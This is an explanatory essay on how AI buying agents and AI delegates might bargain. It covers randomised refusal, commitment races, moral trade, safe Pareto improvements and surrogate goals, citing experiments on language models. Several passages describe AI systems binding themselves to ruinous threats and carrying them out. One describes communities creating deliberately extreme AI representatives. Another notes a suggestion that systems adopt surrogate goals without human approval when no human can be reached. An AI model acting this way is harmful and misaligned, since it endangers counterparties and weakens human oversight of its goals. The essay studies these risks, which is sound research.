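*Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later restatement of randomised refusal from Yudkowsky's fiction, in which the agent refuses only as often as it must to make the demand unprofitable. In that version, refusal isn't a punishment, because the seller may have made an honest mistake about what is fair.

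### How many sellers have to change their price

An agent that always accepts a price of 95 gains 5 for its client. With randomised refusal, the client gains an average of 2.75 from a seller who insists on 95 anyway and 20 from one who drops to 80 because of the policy. If a share d of these sellers drop, the client does better when 20d + 2.75(1 − d) is more than 5, which happens when d is above about 13%. If the agent always refused 95, more than 25% of them would have to drop for the client to do better.

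The policy is fragile because a seller who demands 95 expects only 0.75 less than one who asks 80. If she overestimates the acceptance rate by three percentage points, the high demand looks profitable to her. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a published chance of success gives over-optimistic people an excuse to make a low offer. The agent can widen the margin by accepting 95 only 40% of the time. The seller then expects 14, and the client comes out ahead once about 17% of sellers drop their price.

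Such a policy also deters sellers less when some agents don't follow it. Suppose a seller can't tell buying agents apart, and some always accept while the others accept 95 at a rate of 55%. Demanding 95 from everyone is then profitable if more than about one agent in 21 always accepts. If a quarter always accept, the rest have to cut their acceptance rate to below 43% to deter her. Once 57% always accept, the rest can't deter her even by refusing every time. A client therefore gains little from adopting the policy in a market full of accommodating agents unless sellers can recognise his agent.

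Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to explain why people reject low offers much more often than his formula requires. In the experiment he cites, 79% of people accepted $4 out of $10, but only 45% accepted $3 and 20% accepted $1. The formula would allow acceptance rates of about 71% for $3 and 55% for $1. He suggests that if some people are known to accept almost anything, the others have to refuse more often to make low offers unprofitable. Anger alone would produce the same numbers, so they don't show that people reason this way.

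### Only one draw

Randomised refusal fails if the seller gets a second chance. Suppose she demands 95, the agent refuses, and she then offers 80, which it accepts. She expects 19.25 from the first offer and 9 from the second, a total of 28.25, so opening at 95 is profitable again. It stays profitable at any acceptance rate above zero, as long as she can still get 80 afterwards. She can also try another copy of the same agent, and with two attempts at 95 she expects nearly 28.

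The agent should therefore refuse high prices outright while the seller is still bargaining, and draw a random number to decide whether to accept only when she has made her final offer. If the draw results in a refusal, the talks with this client have to end. This can lose a worthwhile deal, since a seller whose other buyer has dropped out may return a week later and honestly offer 80. But if the agent reopened talks whenever a seller had news, every seller would have a reason to invent some.

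### When each side has its own idea of fairness

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the 2013 principle into a theorem. Each party has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and this set may include outcomes that exploit others. The parties' sets always overlap if each party can always respond to the others' behaviour in a way that keeps it unexploited, and if these responses do not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. The procedure then picks an outcome in the overlap that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off.

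In one of its examples, two players each think they deserve slightly more than the other. For every unit that a player falls short of what it thinks it deserves, it insists that the other get 0.1 less. To apply the same rule to the sale, suppose the agent thinks the fair price is 80, which would gain each side 20, and the seller thinks it is 84, which would gain her 24 and the client 16. For every unit the client's gain falls below 20, the agent wants the seller's gain to fall 0.1 below 20. For every unit the seller's gain falls below 24, she wants the client's gain to fall 0.1 below 16.

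The best outcome that satisfies both is an 88% chance of a sale at about 82.30. The seller then expects 19.56 and the client 15.56, each slightly less than the other side thought they deserved. If the seller had demanded 84 and the agent had accepted just under 83% of the time, she would have expected about the same, but the client would have expected only 13.3. Even in the best outcome, the disagreement costs them about 5 of the 40.

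In a reply to the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side exactly what the other thinks it deserves, which here is 20 for the seller and 16 for the client. This wastes less, but other readers pointed out that either side could then cut the other's share, out of spite or as a threat, without losing anything. With the deduction of 0.1, an agent that allowed the seller 10 less would lose its client 1.

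The theorem doesn't protect a party that considers every outcome fair. In another example, one player objects only if the other does better, and the second cooperates whatever happens. Many outcomes then qualify and the procedure picks one arbitrarily, so the second player may end up with almost nothing. The theorem also assumes that each party has access to the others' actions through something like an idealised device. Two firms' agents that meet in a chat window have no such access, and a seller could misstate what she considers fair.

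### Who decides what is fair

The rule requires a fair price, which Yudkowsky assumes without deriving. He concedes in the 2013 post that two parties' gains have no natural common scale, so there is no single correct way to divide them evenly. That matters less for a purchase, where both sides can measure their gains in money. The agent also has to know the seller's costs, which is a harder problem.

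Suppose she says she can't sell below 85. The surplus would then be only 15, and an even split would put the price at 92.50. If she is lying and the agent believes her, she gains 32.50 instead of 20. To make the lie unprofitable, the agent has to accept 92.50 less than 62% of the time, so a seller whose costs really are 85 loses more than a third of her sales despite asking for an even split. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had proved a general version of this, that no method of bargaining can always capture the whole gain and also give nobody a reason to lie about what a deal is worth to them. Evidence such as a supplier's invoice reduces the loss because the agent no longer has to guess her costs.

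Disagreements about fairness can also be sincere. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes ultimatum experiments in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, and attitudes to fairness differed between the two groups studied. If a seller believes that 85 is fair, the agent will refuse her 21% of the time, and the two sides lose 8.4 on average. If she thinks 81 is fair, it will refuse only about 5% of the time. This gradual rise in refusals is an advantage over a rigid limit of 80, which would lose both sales every time.

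The agent also has to distinguish sellers who choose not to lower their price from sellers who can't. Yudkowsky argues that if somebody designed a robot to reject anything less than $9 of the $10, a person facing it should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%, because otherwise people would build such robots. But nobody should refuse a field's grain because there is too little of it, since refusing won't change the field. A checkout page fixed at 95 is like the robot if the seller chose 95 to get more of the surplus, and like the field if 95 barely covers her costs. People make a similar distinction. They were far more likely to accept $2 when they knew that the rules stopped the other player from offering more.

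### Who bears the loss

Once the seller has demanded 95 and won't move, each refusal loses the client 5. With a refusal rate of 45%, he loses 2.25 on average compared with accepting. If he buys only once, he may ask why he should take that loss to discourage sellers from making such demands of later buyers.

If the seller knew about the policy before she named her price, it could benefit the buyer himself, because she might have offered 80. He would choose the policy in advance if he thought that more than 13% of the sellers who would otherwise demand 95 would lower their price to 80 in response. He regrets it only when the seller demands 95 anyway. If the seller couldn't have known about the policy, his loss from refusing can protect only other clients or his own later purchases. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the equivalent reason for resisting threats, since giving in encourages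 others to make them.

Decision theorists disagree about whether refusing can be rational once the offer has been made. Standard causal decision theory considers only the choice's future effects, so the agent should take the 5. *Ultimatum Game* contrasts this with logical decision theory, which treats the choice as the output of a procedure that the seller may already have predicted. On that view, an agent that accepts a demand for 95 has in effect caused it. According to the page, nobody has formally derived the randomised policy from such a theory. The dispute matters less if the client or provider can fix the agent's policy beforehand, since both theories allow that.

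A provider that runs the policy for thousands of clients can spread the cost among them, but clients will be tempted to opt out. If sellers can't tell who has opted out, a rate of about 5% is enough to make the demand of 95 profitable again.

### Letting the seller know

The seller has to hear about the policy before she settles on a price. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried this before a year-end performance review. The employee told the boss that the chance of staying with the company would be 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. This shows that a person can state such a policy and follow it, but one review isn't enough to tell whether the policy affected the rating. The employee ran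 a risk-analytics team, and a reader warned that in most other workplaces the same move would look like a nasty trick and destroy trust.

Another reader pointed out that the seller may commit first. She can say she fixed her price at 95 before she heard about the schedule. If the agent makes an exception for her, every seller will claim the same thing. If it doesn't, an honest seller who hadn't heard loses 45% of her sales. The best the client can do is publish the policy early, for instance in the agent's first message, before either side mentions a price.

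The seller also has to know how the agent judged her offer. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), one player claims a share of some resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly. If they meet repeatedly, the second player can deter aggressive claims when both see the same imperfect signal, but may be unable to when only the second player sees it. An offer with delivery dates, guarantees and service charges is hard to value, so the agent should tell the seller how much it thinks she is asking for. Otherwise she can't tell that a refusal was a response to her demand.

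Finally, she needs some assurance that the draw is honest, since the client would rather have his agent accept 95 while claiming to refuse it 45% of the time. The employee in *Probabilistic Negotiation* offered to prove the die roll with a hash, a short code computed from a secret number that reveals nothing about the number but lets anyone check it later. An agent could do the same by picking a long random number and sending the seller its hash. She replies with a number of her own, and the agent then reveals its number. A formula that combines the two numbers decides the outcome, so neither side can control it. This proves that the draw was fair, but it can't stop the client from buying the goods through somebody else after a refusal.

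### Whether a language model can follow the odds

An agent told to accept 95 with a probability of 55% may not accept at that rate. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that language models don't follow such instructions. When they asked models to answer "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" almost every time. All eight models behaved this way, switching abruptly at 50%. In a simple betting game, models worked out the correct mixture of choices and then failed to play it.

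The policy fails if a model always accepts when the acceptance rate is above 50% and always refuses when it is below. The seller can gain at most 40 at any price the client would accept, which is twice her fair gain of 20, so the formula always gives a rate above 50%. The model would therefore accept a price of 99 every time, although the formula gives 51%. If the developer lowered the rate to 40% for safety, the same model would refuse every time and would be no better than one with a rigid limit.

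The model might still describe its policy accurately to the seller. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 attempts, but described the distribution correctly when asked. In one family of models, each stage of the training that turns a model into an assistant made the problem worse. A seller who tested such an agent would find that it doesn't refuse, despite its stated policy.

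Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, showed how an opponent could exploit a model that randomizes poorly. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random each time. Even an attacker who has studied the guard succeeds only 75% of the time if its choices are perfectly random. Against these models, the best attack would have succeeded 97% to 99.9% of the time, because each model had one server it almost never inspected.

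A simple remedy is to give the model a random number. When Gu and colleagues did this, all but the smallest models correctly converted the number into a choice with equal odds, and larger ones managed more complicated distributions. Letting a model write its own code to draw the number was less reliable, because the code often produced the same "random" number on every run unless the instructions told the model to use something like the current time. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes a prompting method that reduces the bias, but care is still needed. For a purchase, an ordinary program can draw the number, compare it with the acceptance rate and block the payment if the answer is no, which also prevents the seller from talking the agent out of a refusal.

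Experiments on a related problem support putting the policy in code. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make models respond to a harmless substitute threat exactly as they would to a real one, an idea the next section explains. They tested instructions, further training, and a program that split the decision into three separate requests to the model. On 101 written scenarios, further training and the program worked about equally well and far better than instructions alone, and the program had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

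A developer can build a fixed limit or a payment block today, but randomised refusal is still a proposal for buying agents, and the theorem about fair sets is pure mathematics. Oesterheld and colleagues tested how an agent responds to prewritten threats, so their results don't show whether a threatener would change its behaviour. To test randomised refusal, researchers would need sellers who meet the agent repeatedly, know its acceptance rates and can change their prices. They could then measure whether more than 13% of the sellers who began at 95 came down to 80.

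## When both sides refuse to move

A client who doesn't trust his agent to follow the odds might give it a hard line instead. If the seller commits to 95 and his agent responds by committing to 65, each side is insisting on 35 of the 40 they could share. Neither can then give way, so they lose a sale that both wanted.

### A game in which both sides may commit

Suppose the seller and the agent each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to try to bind themselves. An attempt succeeds with probability q. A side whose attempt fails, for example because the third party to its bet agrees to cancel it, can bargain as usual. If only one side succeeds, it gains 35, and the other gives in and gains 5. If both succeed, there is no sale. If neither does, they split the surplus evenly.

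If the agent doesn't try, the seller expects 35q + 20(1 − q) from trying, or 20 + 15q, which is always more than 20. If the agent tries and she doesn't, she expects 5q + 20(1 − q), or 20 − 15q. If both try, each expects

35q(1 − q) + 5q(1 − q) + 20(1 − q)² = 20 − 20q².

So if the agent tries, she does better by trying too, as long as 20q² is less than 15q, which means q is below 0.75. The table shows her expected result in each case.

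| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Both try | Only she tries | Only the agent tries | Neither tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.75 | 23.75 | 16.25 | 20 |
| 50% | 15 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 70% | 10.2 | 30.5 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 20 |

If an attempt to commit has less than a 75% chance of success, trying is better whatever the other side does, so both try and both average less than 20. At 50%, both attempts succeed in a quarter of the sales, and those sales fail. Neither side would do better by stopping alone, because its expected gain would fall from 15 to 12.5.

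When commitments hold more than 75% of the time, each side wants to be the only one trying to commit. At 90%, a seller who knows that the agent will try expects 6.5 if she stays flexible and 3.8 if she tries too, but she would expect 33.5 if she were the only one trying. If nothing settles who gives way, each side might try with a probability of 0.75/q, where q is the chance that a commitment holds. The other side then does equally well whether or not it tries. At any reliability above 75%, the talks then end in an impasse 56% of the time and each side expects 8.75.

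Smaller demands do less damage. For a demand of d, trying is always better only when q is below (d − 20)/20. If each side tries for 24, the limit is 0.2, and above that limit the same kind of random choice ends in an impasse only 4% of the time and leaves each side with 19.2 on average. If each side tries for all 40, the limit is 1, because yielding leaves a party with nothing, just as an impasse does.

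Economists have used games like this to explain why sensible people fail to agree. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) showed that two rational sides can reach an impasse if each tries to commit without knowing whether its commitment will hold. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen strengthened this explanation in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), using a model in which both sides have reason to make extreme demands. The worked game is simpler than either model because it fixes the demand at 35 and gives both sides the same chance of success.

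A person who swears never to concede can usually find a way out, so q is often low for people, but it is close to 1 for a program that nobody can alter during the talks. Better commitment technology could therefore move AI agents into the part of the table where a clash does the most damage.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems may rush to make binding commitments before they have thought enough. He was writing about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if the other side created it in order to profit, and makes threats itself when it expects others to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other's behaviour.

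A commitment gains nothing if the other side hasn't heard of it, so a party commits "first" only if the other side learns of its commitment before making its own. Each party would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each also gains by committing while the other can still be influenced.

Two well-meaning commitments can lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas from bargaining theory to decide what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash solution, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they fight because they disagree about what counts as bullying.

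Both formulas give a price of 80 in the worked example, but they differ if a law caps the price at 84. The seller can then gain at most 24, while the client can still gain up to 40. The Nash solution stays at 80, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls to 75, which gives the seller 15 and the client 25. A seller committed to the Nash solution and an agent committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would each see the other as a bully, though neither demand would be outrageous.

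People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AI systems might. An AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, and others might be able to inspect the change. Some systems would be hard to punish, and some might not expect to meet others who would exploit a show of weakness. Kokotajlo described the post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though in 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important to think about.

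One reply is that a rational agent would not reward whoever commits first. Against the randomised refusal described earlier, a seller who commits to 95 expects less than an even split, so she has no reason to try. In the comments on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, one reader extended the argument to a party that makes itself as immovable as a rock, much as Yudkowsky extended it to the robot built to reject low offers.

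This deters only a seller who foresees the refusal, but Kokotajlo worries about parties who commit before working out how others will respond. The two sides also need compatible ideas of what is unfair, and the price cap shows they may not have them.

The 2025 post itself gives a different answer, that nobody needs to hurry. A commitment affects another party only once that party has read and checked it. An agent can therefore refuse to look at the seller's commitment, think as long as it likes, bind itself and only then look. The post also suggests a rule to limit the damage if the two commitments overlap. Each side commits to taking 51% of a pie, destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and destroys another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Two such parties end up with 47% each, or 18.8 of the 40. Without the extra punishment, a party could ask for 70% in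 the hope of meeting someone timid, and lose nothing by it.

Days after posting, the writer found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception and yield to anyone who committed before knowing about it. The exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged those parties to commit. But if agents add it, parties benefit from committing before they learn of it, and the race to commit resumes. The writer now thinks the problem may remain serious and defends the proposal only as a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

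Checking also takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it is incompatible with the other's, but a system that sees this promise can exploit it by demanding more.

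The dispute remains open. The replies show that a race is not inevitable among agents that expect unfair commitments to fail, and that there may be more time than Kokotajlo feared. But they don't show that agents who commit separately will choose compatible demands. Both sides have argued from thought experiments, so the likelihood of a race is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Communities with rival values

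The agents could also represent communities that disagree about morality. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine superintelligent delegates searching for deals between such groups. For example, most people might want an ordinary good society while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

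*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) explains the logic with smaller cases. Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return she gives 1% of her income to the poor. In another case, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Both would rather the whole $2,000 went to Oxfam.

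Ord compares every possible deal with the default, meaning what would happen without a trade. A party sincerely refuses any deal that it considers morally worse than the default. If a community believes that a shared territory with factory farms would be worse than no shared territory, the other side can't win it over by waiting, because the walk-away point it states is its real one.

A community can also take a hard line just to get a larger share. Paul eats meat because it's convenient. He could announce that he will eat it at every meal unless Victoria gives 2%, even though he doesn't want to eat that much. If she believes him, he has raised the price of a deal by making up a worse outcome for no deal. Rebecca faces the same risk with Christopher. If he never meant to give anything to gun control, her money would leave the gun-rights cause without keeping any money from gun control.

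The other side has to tell a sincere refusal from a bargaining tactic, just as the buying agent has to tell a seller who can't lower her price from one who won't. One partial test is to offer a swap. A community that sincerely objects to factory farms should be willing to give up some land in exchange for a ban on them. One that demands both the ban and more land is more likely to be bargaining for a larger share. The test makes pretending harder but doesn't prevent it, because a community that expects the test can prepare for it.

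The pretence is harder to detect when a side can choose who negotiates for it. Suppose two communities stand to gain 40 from an agreement, and their representatives evenly split whatever remains after each side has received its representative's minimum. If both representatives are moderates with a minimum of zero, each community gets 20. If the first community instead appoints someone who would sincerely refuse anything below 16, the remaining 24 is split evenly, so the first community gets 28 and the second gets 12. In general, a community gets 20 plus half the difference between its representative's minimum and the other's, so it gains by appointing someone more extreme than its own members, as long as the two minimums add up to no more than 40.

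If both communities choose a minimum of 16, they are back at 20 each. If both choose 24, there is no deal, though every ordinary member would have gladly accepted an even split. A community may struggle to find a human fanatic who is also competent and loyal, but it can create an extreme AI representative by writing different instructions. Questioning the agent won't expose the tactic, because it really would refuse anything below its minimum. To learn whether the community shares that minimum, the other side has to look at how the community chose it.

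How much each side loses in an impasse depends on what it would get without a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists who want to leave nature alone. If winning outright is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, an even chance of winning is worth 50. A compromise that starts with the animals the ecologists care least about might give each side 60 for certain, so two hardliners who refused it would each lose 10 on average. But if each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning, both will turn down the 60 without bluffing.

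Threats can lead to a worse outcome than a failure to trade. For example, a community that cares about animals is worse off if a rival carries out a threat to breed animals in misery than if the two had never dealt with each other. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument, warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value "or even end up worse than nothing", and that preventing them might be quite hard.

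Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help communities trade even if they don't trust one another. The same technology would presumably let a community commit itself to carrying out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill also see little room for trade between views that always want more of the same resources and have very specific ideas about how to use them. Communities with such views have the least to gain from a deal and can gain mainly at each other's expense, so they may be more tempted to threaten than to trade.

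### Making conflict cheaper without agreeing on who should win

Two sides can't agree on a compromise if both expect to win. In the worked game with q at 0.9, a seller and an agent who each think only they will commit both expect 33.5, and no division of 40 can give both that much. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing how the parties bargain so that each is at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. They don't have to agree on what that would have been.

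It works by reducing the losses from conflict, but doesn't necessarily change who wins. A seller who would have taken 35 from an agent that gives way still takes 35.

A simple version adds a fallback for when both commitments hold. The client pays 95, and the seller gives 30 of her 35 profit to a cause that neither side cares about. Each then gains 5, the same as if it had conceded to the other's demand. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents would each choose to adopt an arrangement in which no one does worse than by conceding completely.

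The arrangement is safe only if the parties make the same demands as before. At q = 0.5, both sides try to commit with or without the fallback, and the fallback raises what each expects from 15 to 16.25. At q = 0.9, the fallback reduces the harm from a clash so much that each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. Both then try every time and each expects 7.85, down from 8.75 when fear of an impasse sometimes held them back. The fallback improves the worst outcome but can leave both sides worse off because it makes that outcome more common.

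The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this risk and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects parties to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It has not settled exactly how they would check this.

Another approach improves all the outcomes together, so that the parties have the same reasons to be bold or cautious as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both make diplomatic claims, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10.

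If both countries expect to get close to 5, no single outcome can satisfy them, because the best available one is worth only 7 in total. They can still agree to replace the confrontation with a "token game":

1. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together.
2. They have bound themselves beforehand to turn each pair of papers into a real outcome, if necessary by drawing lots.
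3. Every result worth v in the original dispute becomes worth 0.6v + 2. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of nothing, and joint control is worth 3.2.

By that rule, two papers marked "navy" should give each country a loss of 4 instead of 10. (The paper's table gives 5.5, which doesn't fit its formula.) The countries could achieve this by fighting only half the time and sharing control otherwise. Because the choices differ only in scale, the countries should make the same choices on paper as they would have made at sea. That is an assumption about how people and programs behave, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

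### Where such improvements exist

Not every conflict has an improvement of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player and counted how often one existed. Token games helped in 9.0% of the games, or 10.6% if the players could also agree to destroy some of their own gains. If they could pay each other depending on the result, the figure rose to 46.3%, but in 71% of those cases only one player gained and the other was no worse off.

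An older method, which gives each player's delegate a changed set of goals, worked in only 6.4% of the games. When it worked, the two players nearly always preferred the same version. With token games and payments, they preferred different versions in about 18% of the games that had an improvement, so they would also have had to bargain over which version to use.

Random games are a poor guide to haggling over a price, where every completed sale creates the same total value and only an impasse wastes any. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments can't help in a game with this structure. The worked game has this structure when q is above 0.75. Gains of 33.5 and 6.5 add up to 40, as do two gains of 20, so no payment can improve either outcome for both sides. When q is below 0.75, both sides will certainly try to commit, so they know what they are giving up, and a binding agreement to trade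 at 80 is better for both.

For the harder case, the 2026 paper proposes bringing in an outside investor. Suppose commitments always hold. The seller and the agent each write "commit" or "flexible" on paper, and the goods change hands whatever they write. Payments then give each side the gain it would have had without this arrangement. If both wrote "commit", neither side gains, so the whole 40 goes to the investor, who bought the right to it before the game.

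If the investor thinks this will happen 56% of the time, the right is worth 22.50. The two sides split that money, so each gets 11.25 and, with the 8.75 it expects from the game, can expect a total of 20. A side that wins by committing alone still gets 30 more than the other. For the scheme to work, the sides must not learn the sale price until they have played, and the investor must have no influence on their choices. Neither side may bind itself to a strategy before the sale, because doing so could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

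### Giving an agent a substitute to protect

Some hardliners threaten to do harm rather than just withhold a deal. For such threats, researchers have proposed the surrogate goal, a kind of safe Pareto improvement that one party can adopt for its own agent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.

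Bob can give his agent an extra goal beforehand, so that it cares exactly as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the attack. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her as much to carry out as the attack and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

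Alice's chance of driving Bob out of the market hasn't changed. The surrogate goal protects Bob from the consequences of refusing but does nothing for him when the agent gives in, so it is easier for Alice to accept than a policy of never yielding. However, she has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money.

Alice also has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal, since both threats work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but if Alice hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, that change will affect how the agent responds to real attacks. When a seller simply won't go below 95, there is nothing to substitute, because the harm she does is the lost sale.

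Oesterheld and colleagues' experiments with language models show why the substitution is hard to get right. Training and a three-request program worked better than plain instructions. In one scenario, a fraudulent firm threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a place in its directory. In the substitute version, it threatens to burn the money that the rumours would have cost. The program first asks the model whether a message contains a substitute threat. If it does, a second request has the model rewrite it as the real threat, and a third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, has it answer the rewritten message. A model that could see the original might refuse more often, because it would know that its user was in no danger.

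The researchers asked for 20 answers to each scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the real threat before the change and to the substitute after it. They first had to adjust the instructions because some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones.

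An agent with a surrogate goal should not try to save banknotes from burning when nobody is making a threat. The team wrote 1,216 situations to test this, such as an art installation that involves burning money. Behaviour shifted by 1% to 5% with the three-request program and by about 9% in models that had received extra training. With plain instructions, it shifted by a little over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it didn't. When running the program, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave a usable result.

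The models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, and at each decision they could only give in or refuse. An agent with more options could answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a pile of burning money would be.

The order of the steps may matter as much as accuracy. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands, it has reason to keep the demands moderate because it has a stake in the threats they provoke. If Bob sets the demands first, he can inflate them, knowing that the threats will no longer hurt him, and Alice may refuse to take part.

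The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that developers could accidentally prevent AI systems from adopting surrogate goals, for example by forbidding a system ever to change its goals without human approval. If the system could not reach a human during a conflict, it could not adopt a surrogate goal even when everyone would have wanted it to. The group suggests an exception for that case. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these schemes, even with a lot of background material, and plans to test when models endorse commitments that would rule such schemes out.
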